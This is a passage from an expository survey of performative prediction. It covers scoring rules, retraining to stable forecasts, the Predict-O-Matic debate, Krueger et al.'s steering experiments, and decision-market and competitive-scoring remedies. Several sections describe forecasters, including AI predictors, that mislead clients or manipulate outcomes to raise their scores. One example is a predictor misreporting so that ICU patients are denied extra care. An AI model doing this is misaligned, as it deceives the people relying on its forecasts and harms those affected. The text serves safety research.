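Oesterheld and colleagues also show that these failures aren't rare. If we draw a smooth response function at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is *performatively optimal*, their term for a report that scores best once its own effect is taken into account. But this result counts even tiny errors as failures, and in practice the size of the error matters more.

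At a best report strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative is zero, and rearranging it gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p).

The error is therefore the slope of the response function multiplied by a ratio that depends only on the scoring rule. Suppose the client knows that the absolute value of the slope is at most L. Under the Brier rule the ratio is p − 0.5, so the error is at most L/2. For an expert with slight influence, say L = 0.01, the error is at most half a percentage point.

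The logarithmic score does better, with a maximum error of about 0.22L. It also imposes an unlimited penalty on anyone who declares an event certain and is wrong. Under this rule the famous analyst no longer calls the funding certain, but she still misleads investors by reporting about 0.82 when the true probability is 0.71.

Oesterheld and colleagues then choose a rule that makes the ratio as small as they like. They use g(p) = e^(Kp), with K large. The derivative of this function is K times the function itself, so the ratio is 1/K everywhere and the error is at most L/K. With K = 10, the famous analyst reports 0.70, and the true probability is 0.65. With K = 50, she reports 0.62, and the true probability is 0.61. To set K, the client needs to know only the bound L, not the response function.

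However, this rule makes the expert's stakes depend enormously on which probability she is reporting. With K = 50, a given small mistake costs her about 72 billion times as much when the true probability is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. If the mistake costs her one cent at 0.25, it costs her about 720 million dollars at 0.75. No client could pay a person on these terms, and an AI model trained with such a rule might forecast well in one part of the range and badly in another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a cleverer rule could not avoid this, because the disparity has to grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The exponential rule also gives the expert a strong preference for the highest fixed point when there are several.

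For three or more outcomes, even this expensive solution no longer works. If the client knows only the bound L, no proper rule can bring the error below a certain level, which is roughly proportional to L when L is small.

With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. The bowl has contour lines, along which its height stays the same. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function under which moving the report sideways, along a contour, shifts the true probabilities uphill, towards distributions that earn a higher score. The sideways error lowers the expert's score very little, because the bowl slopes almost at right angles to it. Making the bowl steeper doesn't help, because it multiplies both her gain and her loss. This can't happen with two outcomes, because there is no sideways direction.

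The theorem rules out perfection, but the error it proves unavoidable is small, about 0.013L for small L, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true lists of probabilities. A well-designed rule for three outcomes might therefore do much better than the Brier score.

All of this assumes that the forecast may affect the event in any way within the limit L. A client who knows that the forecast affects the event only through his own choice of policy could instead ask for a separate forecast conditional on each policy. Boeken and colleagues study scoring rules suited to such forecasts.

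### Errors in simulation

To measure the errors under the Brier rule, Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best report for many artificial response functions. With two outcomes, they used straight lines with slopes from 0 to 1 and varied the position of the fixed point. For slopes up to 0.5, the worst error they found was as large as the theory allows, reaching 25 percentage points at a slope of 0.5. The worst error was smaller for steeper lines, because the expert can't report a probability above 1 and because nearly every forecast is close to true when the slope is close to 1.

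They also tried five outcomes. Each response function was a table of five random probability distributions, and the true distribution was their average, weighted by the expert's forecast. They generated 1,000 tables and abandoned 52 because the calculation took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average distance between the best report and the true distribution was 0.100, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Half of these distances were between 0.042 and 0.138. The average distance from the best report to the fixed point was 0.152.

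The size of the expert's errors depended on which forecast was correct as well as on how much influence the expert had. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from giving all five outcomes equal probability. They also tended to be larger when the response was steeper, but that correlation was somewhat weaker (0.31, compared with 0.41). The same is true of the start-up analysts, whose stake in the event would vanish if the correct forecast were 0.5.

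These experts were very influential, however. The line Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their results implies that, on average, a change in the forecast moved the truth by up to 56% as much in the most sensitive direction. Few pollsters or economists can have that much effect. The simulations are better evidence about a forecaster that everybody consults and believes, which is what worries people about oracle AI.

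### Fining an expert who misreports

If the score alone can't keep an expert honest, the client might also audit her report. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an audit in which the expert pays a fine if she is caught misreporting. She is more likely to be caught the further her report is from the truth.

In Chan's "drift" model, the event would have probability q if the expert simply reported q, and any other report p drags the true probability part of the way towards it:

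f(p) = αp + (1−α)q.

Both start-up analysts fit this description, with q = 0.6 and α equal to 0.3 or 0.5. Let the chance of being caught be (p−q)² and the fine be c. Under the Brier rule, Chan's formula for the best report then becomes

p = q + α(2q − 1)/(2c + 2 − 4α),

as long as the fine is large enough for the formula to apply and the answer lies between 0 and 1. For the famous analyst this is 0.6 + 0.05/c. A fine of 1, as large as the whole difference between the best and worst possible Brier scores, brings her report down from 1 to 0.65. A fine of 10 brings it down to 0.605.

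But no fine brings it down to 0.6. Chan proves that under any strictly proper rule and any fine, reporting q is never optimal unless q is 0, 0.5 or 1. As before, the chance of being caught in a small lie grows with the square of the lie's size, while the gain grows in proportion to its size, so the gain from a small enough lie exceeds the expected fine.

Chan's solution is to drop the scoring rule and pay the expert a flat fee, while keeping the audits. The expert's report then affects her pay only through the fine, so her best choice is to report q and avoid any risk of being fined. Many human experts already work this way, on a salary with penalties for misconduct.

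This scheme has serious drawbacks, most of which Chan acknowledges. The auditor needs to tell how far the report was from q, but if he knew q he would hardly need the expert, and a wrong forecast can look as plausible as a right one. It is also unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm. Finally, a flat fee gives the expert no reason to work harder at finding out q, although Chan's model avoids this problem by assuming she already knows it.

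A further difficulty arises in Chan's other model, "reversion", in which confident forecasts make the event less predictable. For instance, a candidate's supporters may stay at home if they hear that she is almost certain to win. A forecast p moves the true probability a fraction 4(p−0.5)² of the way from q to 0.5. If q is 0.9, an expert on a flat fee will report 0.9 to satisfy the auditor, and the candidate's chance will fall to 0.644. The audit therefore makes the expert publish a forecast that is wrong by more than 25 percentage points. The correct public forecast would have been about 0.78, but the auditor would have to know how voters respond to forecasts in order to require it.

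## A predictor retrained on the world it has changed

Retraining can bring a machine-learning system to a correct forecast even if nobody knows the response function, whereas a pollster has to know how voters will respond. Suppose a company builds a model that forecasts whether start-ups will raise their next round of funding, and investors respond to it as they did to the less famous analyst, so that f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p. At first the model gives every start-up of a certain kind a probability of 0.5. Over the next year 57% of them raise the money, and the company retrains the model on those results, so it now forecasts 0.57. If the company keeps retraining it each year, the next two shares are 59.1% and 59.7%, and the forecasts approach 0.6, the only correct one.

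The analyst, who knew f and wanted the highest Brier score, reported 0.675. The company uses the same Brier score but gets 0.6, because each round of training selects the forecast that would have best fitted last year's results, without accounting for what would have happened if the forecast had been different. To work out what a trained forecaster will report, we therefore need to know how its developers both trained and scored it.

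### Stable and optimal predictors

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020), which gave the field its name, distinguished these two results. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's later survey has the same main title.) The predictor in the 2020 paper is a list of parameters θ, such as the weights in a bank's credit-scoring model, and using it produces data with a distribution D(θ). For example, if the model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

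A predictor is *performatively stable* if no alternative would do better on the data that using it produces. It is *performatively optimal* if it does best when each candidate is judged on the data that using that candidate would produce. The start-up model is stable at 0.6, because 60% of the start-ups then get their money and no other forecast fits that result better. The optimal forecast, 0.675, isn't stable, because it would produce a share of 62.25% and retraining would start to move the forecast back towards 0.6.

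Perdomo and colleagues give an example that I simplify here to a single forecast p. A coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μ + ε(p − 0.5), where ε measures how strongly the coin responds to the forecast. The stable forecast is 0.5 + μ/(1−ε), and the optimal one is 0.5 + μ/(1−2ε). The two are equal when ε is zero, and the gap between them grows as ε increases. The start-up model is this coin with μ = 0.07 and ε = 0.3.

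A predictor can be stable without doing any good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, discusses hospital models that predict which patients will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient may die as a result. A hospital that retrained such a model on its own records might find that the deaths matched the predictions and see nothing to correct.

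### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable predictor if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The loss, which is a score with its sign reversed, must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ, and β limits how quickly its slope can change when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable predictor to at most εβ/γ of what it was.

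For a single probability under the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, where ε is the steepest slope of f. The start-up model's distance from 0.6 therefore shrinks to 0.3 times its previous value each year, from 0.1 to 0.03 to 0.009. Treutlein and Hudson, who applied these ideas to oracle AI, point out that retraining replaces p with f(p) under any strictly proper rule. A steepest slope below 1 is therefore enough for convergence under any such rule.

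Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the convergence theorem as an algorithmic counterpart to the 1954 result on public forecasts. The 1954 result showed that a correct forecast exists, and the convergence theorem gives a way to reach it without requiring a correct private forecast to start from.

Retraining can fail when the response is steeper, as repeated correction did for the pollster whose contrary voters responded with a slope of −1.5. Perdomo and colleagues also describe an event that happens exactly when its forecast probability is below 0.5. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. No forecast is stable, and the optimal one is 0.5, which limits the error to 0.5.

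The choice of loss also affects whether the forecasts settle. Suppose f(p) = 0.6 − 0.2p, a weak response, and the company grades forecasts by absolute error instead of the Brier score's squared error. A forecast of 0 makes the probability 0.6, and the forecast that best fits those results is 1. That lowers the probability to 0.4, so the next forecast is 0 again. Under the Brier score, the forecasts would quickly converge to 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a loss without enough curvature can produce this kind of cycle however weak the response is.

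One remedy is to keep the old data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses datasets from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. This can help with the contrary voters. If the pollster publishes the average of all past results instead of the latest result, her forecasts go from 52% to 49%, 51.3%, 50.9% and then the correct 50.8%.

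These results matter less when the predictor has little influence, because the stable and optimal predictors are then close together. Perdomo and colleagues put a limit on the distance between them, and for a single probability under the Brier score that limit is ε. For the start-up model, the limit is 0.3 and the actual distance is 0.075. For the famous analyst's response function, which has a slope of 0.5, the distance is 0.4.

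The guarantees are harder to apply to neural networks, whose loss generally isn't convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that even when all the conditions hold, retraining only approaches the stable predictor, so people stop once the updates become small enough.

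### Training that takes the outcome as given

Developers usually train a network in small steps instead of refitting it completely. After each forecast and outcome, the training program calculates how the score would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different but the outcome had stayed the same. Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a *stop-gradient*, after the software command for treating a quantity as constant when calculating a derivative.

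The derivative of an expert's expected score has two terms: g′(p)(f(p) − p), which rewards accuracy, and f′(p)g(p), which rewards shifting the event's probability in a direction that raises the score. Because gradient training holds the outcome constant, its average step contains only the first term, which is zero at a fixed point, where f(p) = p. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

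They also show that training converges to a fixed point if f has a slope below 1 at that point and training starts nearby and takes small enough steps. The slope can be steeply negative, because small steps don't overshoot, so training would still converge with the contrary voters.

When there are several fixed points, the result depends on where training starts. The newspaper's forecast of a bank run would be correct at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. At 0.6 the response function crosses the diagonal from below, so training moves the forecast away from that point on either side. A predictor that starts at 0.5 ends up at 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 ends up at 0.9. The starting value determines whether a run is unlikely or probable, without anyone choosing between the two. Treutlein and Hudson still consider such a predictor safer than one that picks the outcome with the best score, but they would prefer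 one that forecasts only what it can't influence.

Some other training methods bring the second term back. Suppose the company tries many forecasts, records the average score each one earns, and keeps the best. It will eventually settle on 0.675. *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action from experience, can work this way. So can *policy gradients*, which make high-scoring actions more frequent.

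The stronger the influence, the sooner this would happen. For the start-up model, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.675 differ in expected score by about 0.002, so the company would need roughly 30,000 results for each forecast before the difference reached two standard errors. With the famous analyst's influence, about 420 results for each forecast would be enough to distinguish 0.6 from 1.

### The Predict-O-Matic

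Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, imagined a much more capable predictor in his short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). Its makers train it only to predict accurately, but it ends up interfering with the world. People trust it so much that stocks rise because it predicts they will. An engineer in the story points out that the machine's answer can affect the event it describes. If training favours whatever turns out to be accurate, it can favour answers that make themselves true, although nobody asked the machine to influence anything.

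John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that this would happen by default. The machine's model of the world might well include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, but it wouldn't necessarily identify that object as the machine itself. The machine would have to learn about itself by observation, as a neuroscientist learns about her own brain. Maxwell also argued that the machine couldn't take its own forecast into account while still computing it. He offered the prize for a convincing account of how such a "dualist" machine could go wrong.

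A commenter called evhub replied that a dualist machine would be wastefully complicated, because it would contain one set of information for making predictions and another for modelling a machine that makes the same predictions. Training tends to favour simple models, so the two would probably merge. Maxwell answered that the training data usually contain nothing about the machine, and that a compression program has no special advantage in compressing its own source code. On timing, Demski thought the machine might come to predict its own answer fairly well, even if never exactly.

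A discussion with Lukas Finnveden came closer to the source of the disagreement. Maxwell was thinking of a machine trained on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, while Finnveden was thinking of one that learns from the results of its own forecasts. Finnveden agreed that training on fixed data probably wouldn't produce a machine that looks for self-fulfilling forecasts, but he thought the second kind of training would. He also worried that developers could switch to it without realizing that the change mattered.

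The mathematics supports Finnveden's distinction but complicates his conclusion. Gradient steps that take each outcome as given lead towards fixed points. Selecting whichever forecasts score best can instead lead to a forecast that isn't a fixed point, as when the start-up model reports 0.675.

A machine also doesn't need to recognise itself to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Demski described a person who keeps asking the machine what he will do next and often follows its answer. His behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its forecasts increasingly work as instructions.

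Maxwell gave more examples in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. Suppose machine A forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it is plausible, and A has learned from its data that machine B is always right. In the draft, a minister consults B and acts on its answer. Any draft in which B is wrong looks implausible, so A keeps revising until it reaches a draft in which B's forecast comes true because the minister acted on it. A has then found a self-fulfilling prophecy without any information about itself. Maxwell later admitted that the revisions might not always end this way, since fixing one inconsistency can create another.

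As a remedy, he suggested asking what will happen if everyone ignores the forecast, and then, separately, what will happen if people take some particular action.

### Steering by very simple learners

The Predict-O-Matic is imaginary, and it is hard to say what such a machine would know about itself. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) experimented with learners far too simple to have any such knowledge, to find out when a learner would improve its score by changing its future data. I will call this steering.

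In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round and so perfectly predictable. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number reduces this to about 1.25. The learner consists only of its two current predictions, which gradient training adjusts.

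The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The learner is trained only on the immediate reward, so it should learn to defect, and it is steering if it learns to cooperate.

Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with *population-based training*, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, copies of the best-scoring fifth replace the worst-scoring fifth. They also tried two other methods on the second test:

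| Training method | How often learners steered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Almost never, in either test |
| Population-based training | Often, in both tests, with large populations and short intervals |
| A second learning process that rewards total score over several rounds | Only when the interval was longer than one round |
| Q-learning, with a specially chosen starting point | In 10 of 30 runs |
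| Q-learning, without that starting point | Never |

Each test kept the same goal across training methods, so the steering came from the training method. Selection can favour steering because a learner that has made its own future easier will later look better than its competitors. This doesn't fully explain the results, since population-based training produced cooperation even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so cooperation appears alongside high rewards. The Q-learning runs support this idea because they went wrong without any selection step, though only when given an artificial memory and a fixed first state.

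Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they were recommended, and they visited less often if they disliked the recommendations. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, so it could not be seen in weaker recommenders. Because the researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation, we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be on a real news site.

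One attempt to prevent steering moved learners between copies of the environment, so that any change a learner made would benefit a different learner. This reduced steering to almost normal levels in the two simple tests, although groups of ten learners with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work for the recommender.

A company could create the same problem by choosing among forecasting models according to their live results. Suppose it runs several versions of the start-up model, each with its own start-ups and investors, and keeps the versions with the best Brier scores. It will tend to keep a version that reports 0.675 over one that reports 0.6. If the company instead publishes the average of ten versions and scores them all on the same start-ups, each version has only a tenth of the influence. All ten will then report about 0.604, even if each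 maximises its own score. Treutlein and Hudson prove more generally that the upper limit on a forecaster's error shrinks in proportion to its weight in the average.

### Training on questions that are already resolved

Developers can avoid rewarding a forecaster for influencing outcomes by training it on questions whose outcomes are already settled. If a start-up raised its money in 2019, no answer the model gives today can change that. The response function is therefore flat, and the second term of the derivative is zero. Q-learning, policy gradients and selection by score also give no advantage to steering in this case.

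But training on old questions doesn't prepare the model for the effect of its own forecasts. Suppose 57% of start-ups raise money when nobody publishes a forecast, and the model learns to report 0.57. Once investors can read its forecasts, the share rises to 59.1%, and the model's forecast is 2.1 percentage points too low.

A more capable model might anticipate this and report a fixed point instead. Its training results can't confirm that it will, however, because a model that steers whenever it can would score the same on old questions as one that never steers.

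The company will also want to update its training data, and after a year the newly resolved questions will include some about start-ups whose investors read the forecasts. Training the next version on those results repeats the process that led from 0.57 towards 0.6. If the company releases several versions to separate groups of investors and keeps the one with the best live record, it rewards steering again.

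## A forecast that triggers the policy that falsifies it

Retraining can lead a forecaster to a correct forecast only if one exists, and there may be none when somebody makes a yes-or-no decision based on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a stylised epidemic. A health ministry orders social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and otherwise does nothing. Distancing always keeps cases low, and without it there are always many. Any forecast above one half, such as 0.9, therefore leads to distancing and few cases, while any other forecast, such as 0.1, leads to no distancing and many cases. Every forecast from 0 to 1 is therefore wrong. The 1954 theorem doesn't apply, because the response jumps at one half.

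A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that used short horizons, over which new public-health measures would have little effect. But a ministry deciding whether to order distancing needs to know what will happen after its decision.

### One forecast for each policy

The forecaster can give the ministry two numbers instead of one. She puts the probability of many cases at 1 if the ministry does nothing and at 0 if it orders distancing. The ministry chooses the policy with the lower number, few cases follow, and both forecasts are correct. Together they make a *conditional forecast*, a set of forecasts for each value of another variable, which here is the policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes conditional forecasts of global temperatures under several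 emissions scenarios.

Boeken and colleagues draw causal graphs to find out when this works. In these graphs, an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects. In the epidemic, one arrow runs from the forecast to the policy and another from the policy to the cases. Once we know the ministry has ordered distancing, it makes no difference to the cases which forecast persuaded it.

Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed exactly when the conditioning variable blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome, a property called *d-separation*. "Guaranteed" means that a correct forecast exists however the variables in the graph respond to each other. If some path avoids the policy, the outcome could respond along that path in a way that makes every forecast wrong. A correct forecast may still exist, as it does for the radio station and the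 ring road, but we can't establish that from the graph alone.

The epidemic forecast would lose its guarantee if it frightened people into staying at home without waiting for an order. The forecast would then affect cases directly as well as through the policy. The forecaster could restore the guarantee by conditioning on how much people go out as well as on the policy, but she would have to make more forecasts.

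A vague description of the policy causes a similar problem. "Distancing" might mean closing schools for a week or closing everything for three months, and the forecast could influence which of these the ministry chooses. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks how much he would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify the dish. A prediction that he won't enjoy a restaurant might lead him to order something cheap there, which would make the prediction come true.

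The guarantee also fails if the policy and the outcome share a hidden cause. Suppose the ministry sees hospital figures that the forecaster doesn't, and they are alarming half the time. With distancing, the probability of many cases is 0.4 if the figures are alarming and 0.1 if they aren't. If the forecast frightens the ministry into distancing every time, the probability of many cases given distancing is 0.25. If the forecast is reassuring, the ministry orders distancing only when the figures are alarming, and the probability given distancing is 0.4. So the right number for "cases if there is distancing" depends on the forecast. If the forecaster could get the hospital figures, conditioning on them as well would solve this.

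Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard in practice to justify the assumption that no such path remains.

### Talking the client out of the better project

A proper scoring rule may not lead an expert to report the correct conditional forecast, even where one exists. Suppose a client can fund one of two projects. Project A succeeds with probability 0.5 and project B with probability 0.2. The client asks an expert for both probabilities, funds the project she rates more likely to succeed, and pays her by the Brier score for that project only, because he never learns whether the other would have succeeded.

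If she reports honestly, he funds A, and her expected score is −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. If she says A has a probability of only 0.1, he funds B. Her forecast for B is accurate, so her expected score is −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16. She does better by lying about A, and nobody will test the lie because he doesn't fund A. Boeken and colleagues use a similar example, adapted from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm.

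Hudson describes a medical version in which an intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for these patients is correct. A forecast of exactly 70% has the best expected score, because the patients then get no extra care and 90% of them die, which is reasonably close to the forecast.

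Asking for conditional forecasts doesn't solve the problem if the predictor maximises its score. Suppose the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the predictor reports both risks honestly, the patients get extra care and its expected Brier score is −0.16. If it instead puts the risk with extra care above 90%, the patients don't get extra care, so only its accurate 90% forecast is scored, and its expected score is −0.09.

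Othman and Sandholm proved that a client who always takes the action that looks best cannot solve this problem by switching to another symmetric scoring rule. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the client can use it without specifying which outcomes he prefers. Under an ordinary symmetric rule, an honest expert expects the same score from a project with a 0.2 chance of success as from one with a 0.8 chance, since the two differ only in which outcome is called success. Because the curve G of expected scores is strictly convex, she expects a lower score from a project with a 0.5 chance than from either of these. Her expected scores therefore cannot match the client's ranking, which puts 0.8 first, 0.5 second and 0.2 last.

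The expert may also have reason to lie about the project that the client does fund. Suppose a foundation funds a long shot if its forecast chance of success is at least 0.2, and otherwise funds a project with a 0.5 chance. The long shot's real chance is 0.1. If the expert reports 0.1, the foundation funds the other project and her expected score is −0.25. If she reports 0.2, it funds the long shot and her expected score rises to −0.10. Boeken and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on how the client might react to forecasts, every nontrivial ordinary scoring rule gives the expert reason to lie in some case.

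*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats the known repairs as interchangeable ways of scoring advice against something that the advice doesn't select. The simplest is to score the expert on a quantity that was settled before the decision, such as how many people were infected on the day of the forecast. This is useful only if experts who estimate current infections well also predict the effects of policies well.

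### Sometimes funding the worse project

The client could choose at random, usually funding the project that looks better but sometimes the other. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011), he also divides the expert's score by the probability he had given to choosing the project he funded. Randomising the choice is different from asking the expert to randomise her forecast.

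Suppose the client funds the better-looking project with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the expert is honest, he funds A nine times in ten, and each time her score for A is divided by 0.9. The two factors cancel, so A contributes −0.25 to her expected score. B likewise contributes −0.16, for a total of −0.41. If she calls A's chance 0.1, the client usually funds B. He still funds A one time in ten, and her score for it is then divided by 0.1, so her wrong forecast counts in full and her expected total falls to −0.57.

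Chen and colleagues prove that the client must give every action some chance of being chosen if he wants experts to have a strict incentive to be honest about all of them. If two experts disagree only about an action he will never take, they expect the same score from any given report, so no payment can make each strictly prefer to report her own view.

To get honest forecasts, the client must sometimes choose badly, which in the example lowers his project's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.47. Choosing badly less often makes the scores more extreme. If he gives B a one-in-a-thousand chance of funding, and B is funded and succeeds after a forecast of 0.2, the expert loses 640 points. The possible loss grows without limit as the chance of funding B approaches zero. To guarantee that no penalty exceeds 100 points under the Brier rule, he has to give every action at least a 1% chance.

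Some actions are too bad to take even occasionally. The intensive-care unit, for example, would have to withhold extra care at random from patients who needed it. Hudson adds that people often don't know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that a machine-learning system would need an enormous amount of training data to learn from very rare actions.

Chen and colleagues designed their scheme for *decision markets*, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson, in which experts take turns forecasting the results of each possible action and are paid for improving on the previous forecast. Suppose a manager will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time, and the market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she corrects only A's number, the manager still hires B, and she earns nothing. If she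 also lowers B's number below 70%, the manager hires A, and she is paid for her correction. She prefers A because she knows something about A that the market doesn't, even if A is no easier to predict. Dividing the payment by the probability of the action taken removes this motive too.

### Paying for success

If the client pays the expert one point whenever the project succeeds, she expects 0.5 points from A and 0.2 from B, so she wants him to fund A. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends one action and forecasts its outcome, and ask which payments make her honest about both. With such payments, the client can follow her recommendation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* also proposes asking for a recommendation to avoid random choices.

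Paying the expert only for success doesn't make her forecast accurate. She earns the same whether she gives A a probability of 0.5 or 0.9, because the client funds A in both cases. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small strictly proper score for the chosen action. With the client's utility and the score both between 0 and 1, they multiply the score by a number Δ smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions. The score is then too small for the expert to gain by steering the client to a worse action.

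In the example the difference is 0.3, so the client could use Δ = 0.2 and a score of 1 minus the squared error:

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Project funded | Payment for success | Payment for accuracy | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | A | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.650 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | A | 0.5 | 0.118 | 0.618 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | B | 0.2 | 0.168 | 0.368 |

The expert now does best by getting A funded and reporting its true probability. She still has no reason to be accurate about B, as long as she gives it a lower probability than A.

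If the client cares only about success, he can pay one point for success plus the full Brier score, without knowing the difference between the projects. An honest expert then expects q − q(1−q), or q², from a project that succeeds with probability q, so a better project always has a higher expected payment. The same bonus gave the newspaper's expert a reason to cause a bank run, but it does no harm here because the client also wants the project to succeed.

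This scheme requires the client to be able to value what happens. He doesn't need to write down his preferences in advance, because he can decide how much to pay after seeing the result. But Hudson points out that some outcomes could change his preferences or prevent him from reporting them honestly. An adviser paid according to how satisfied the client says he is would benefit from recommending whatever makes him easy to satisfy. The scheme also gives the forecaster a stake in events, and the attraction of oracle AI was that it had none.

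### Charging only for inaccuracy

The expert gained by steering the client towards B because the Brier score penalises unpredictability, q(1−q), as well as inaccuracy, (p−q)². Boeken and colleagues propose to charge her only for the inaccuracy. The client can't calculate this directly, since he doesn't know q, but he can estimate it if he takes the same action several times. If she forecasts p and a share s of n attempts succeed, her penalty is

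(s − p)² − s(1−s)/(n−1).

The second term removes, on average, the part of the gap between s and p that is due to chance.

Two attempts are enough. Suppose the client funds two projects like A after the expert forecasts 0.5, and each has a 0.5 chance of success, independent of the other. If one succeeds and one fails, the formula gives −0.25, which is a reward for the expert. If both succeed or both fail, she pays a penalty of 0.25. The two cases are equally likely, so she pays nothing on average. If she had forecast 0.9, she would have paid 0.16 on average, which is her squared error. With so few attempts, the payments depend heavily on luck, but the incentive is still right for an expert who cares only about her average payment.

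This method also works for single forecasts that have a fixed point. For the analysts who exaggerated a start-up's chances, the average penalty would be zero if they reported 0.6 and positive if they reported anything else. But the client needs several outcomes that follow from the same forecast, which he can get from a hundred similar start-ups or patients but not from one presidential election.

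The method also leaves the expert indifferent about which project the client funds. If she is honest, he funds A and she expects to pay nothing. If she understates A's prospects and he funds B, her forecast for B is accurate, so she again expects to pay nothing. She no longer gains by misleading him, but she doesn't lose either. To make her strictly prefer honesty about both projects, he must again give each project some chance of being funded.

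The same condition makes retraining much easier. Suppose a company trains a model to forecast outcomes separately for each action, every action is sometimes taken, and the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of training, given enough data and a flexible enough model, then yields correct forecasts that further retraining won't change.

### Two experts who compete

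Hudson's solution lets the client always take the best action, without choosing at random or putting a value on outcomes. The client asks two or more experts for conditional forecasts and pays each of them her own score minus the average score of the others. An expert gains nothing by steering the client towards a more predictable project, because everyone's score rises equally, so she can do better than her rivals only by being more accurate.

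The client also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In Hudson's main version, he believes the most favourable forecast he receives for each project. Here are the expected payments to two experts who both know the true probabilities and both report 0.2 for project B:

| Expert 1's forecast for A | Expert 2's forecast for A | Project funded | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | A | 0 | 0 |
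| 0.1 | 0.5 | A | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | B | 0 | 0 |

If both experts understate A's chance, either can gain 0.16 by telling the truth, so the shared lie isn't stable. Believing the most favourable forecast also protects against exaggeration. If both experts put B's chance at 0.9, either can switch to the true 0.2 while the client still funds B because of the other's forecast. She then gains 0.49 at her rival's expense. Hudson proves that the client takes his preferred action in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no expert can gain by changing her report alone, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this for every set of preferences the client might have.

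A client who doesn't want to discard the less favourable forecasts can average them if there are two experts and his preferences satisfy a standard condition for maximising expected utility. With three or more experts, one honest expert may be unable to shift the average enough to change the client's choice. Hudson's 2024 preprint deals with this by occasionally leaving one expert out of the average at random.

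Competition also makes it practical to describe actions in great detail. The client can divide the possible actions into two halves, ask for forecasts about each, keep the better half and repeat. A thousand possible actions would take about ten rounds, and Hudson proves that the forecasters still have an incentive to be honest in every round.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated client with random preferences usually chose the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson trained the networks to account for how their forecasts would affect the client's choice, so that ordinary training would reward manipulation.

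Networks trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about the actions the client took. But their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the client's utility stopped rising. With competitive scoring, accuracy improved on both measures and the client's utility kept rising.

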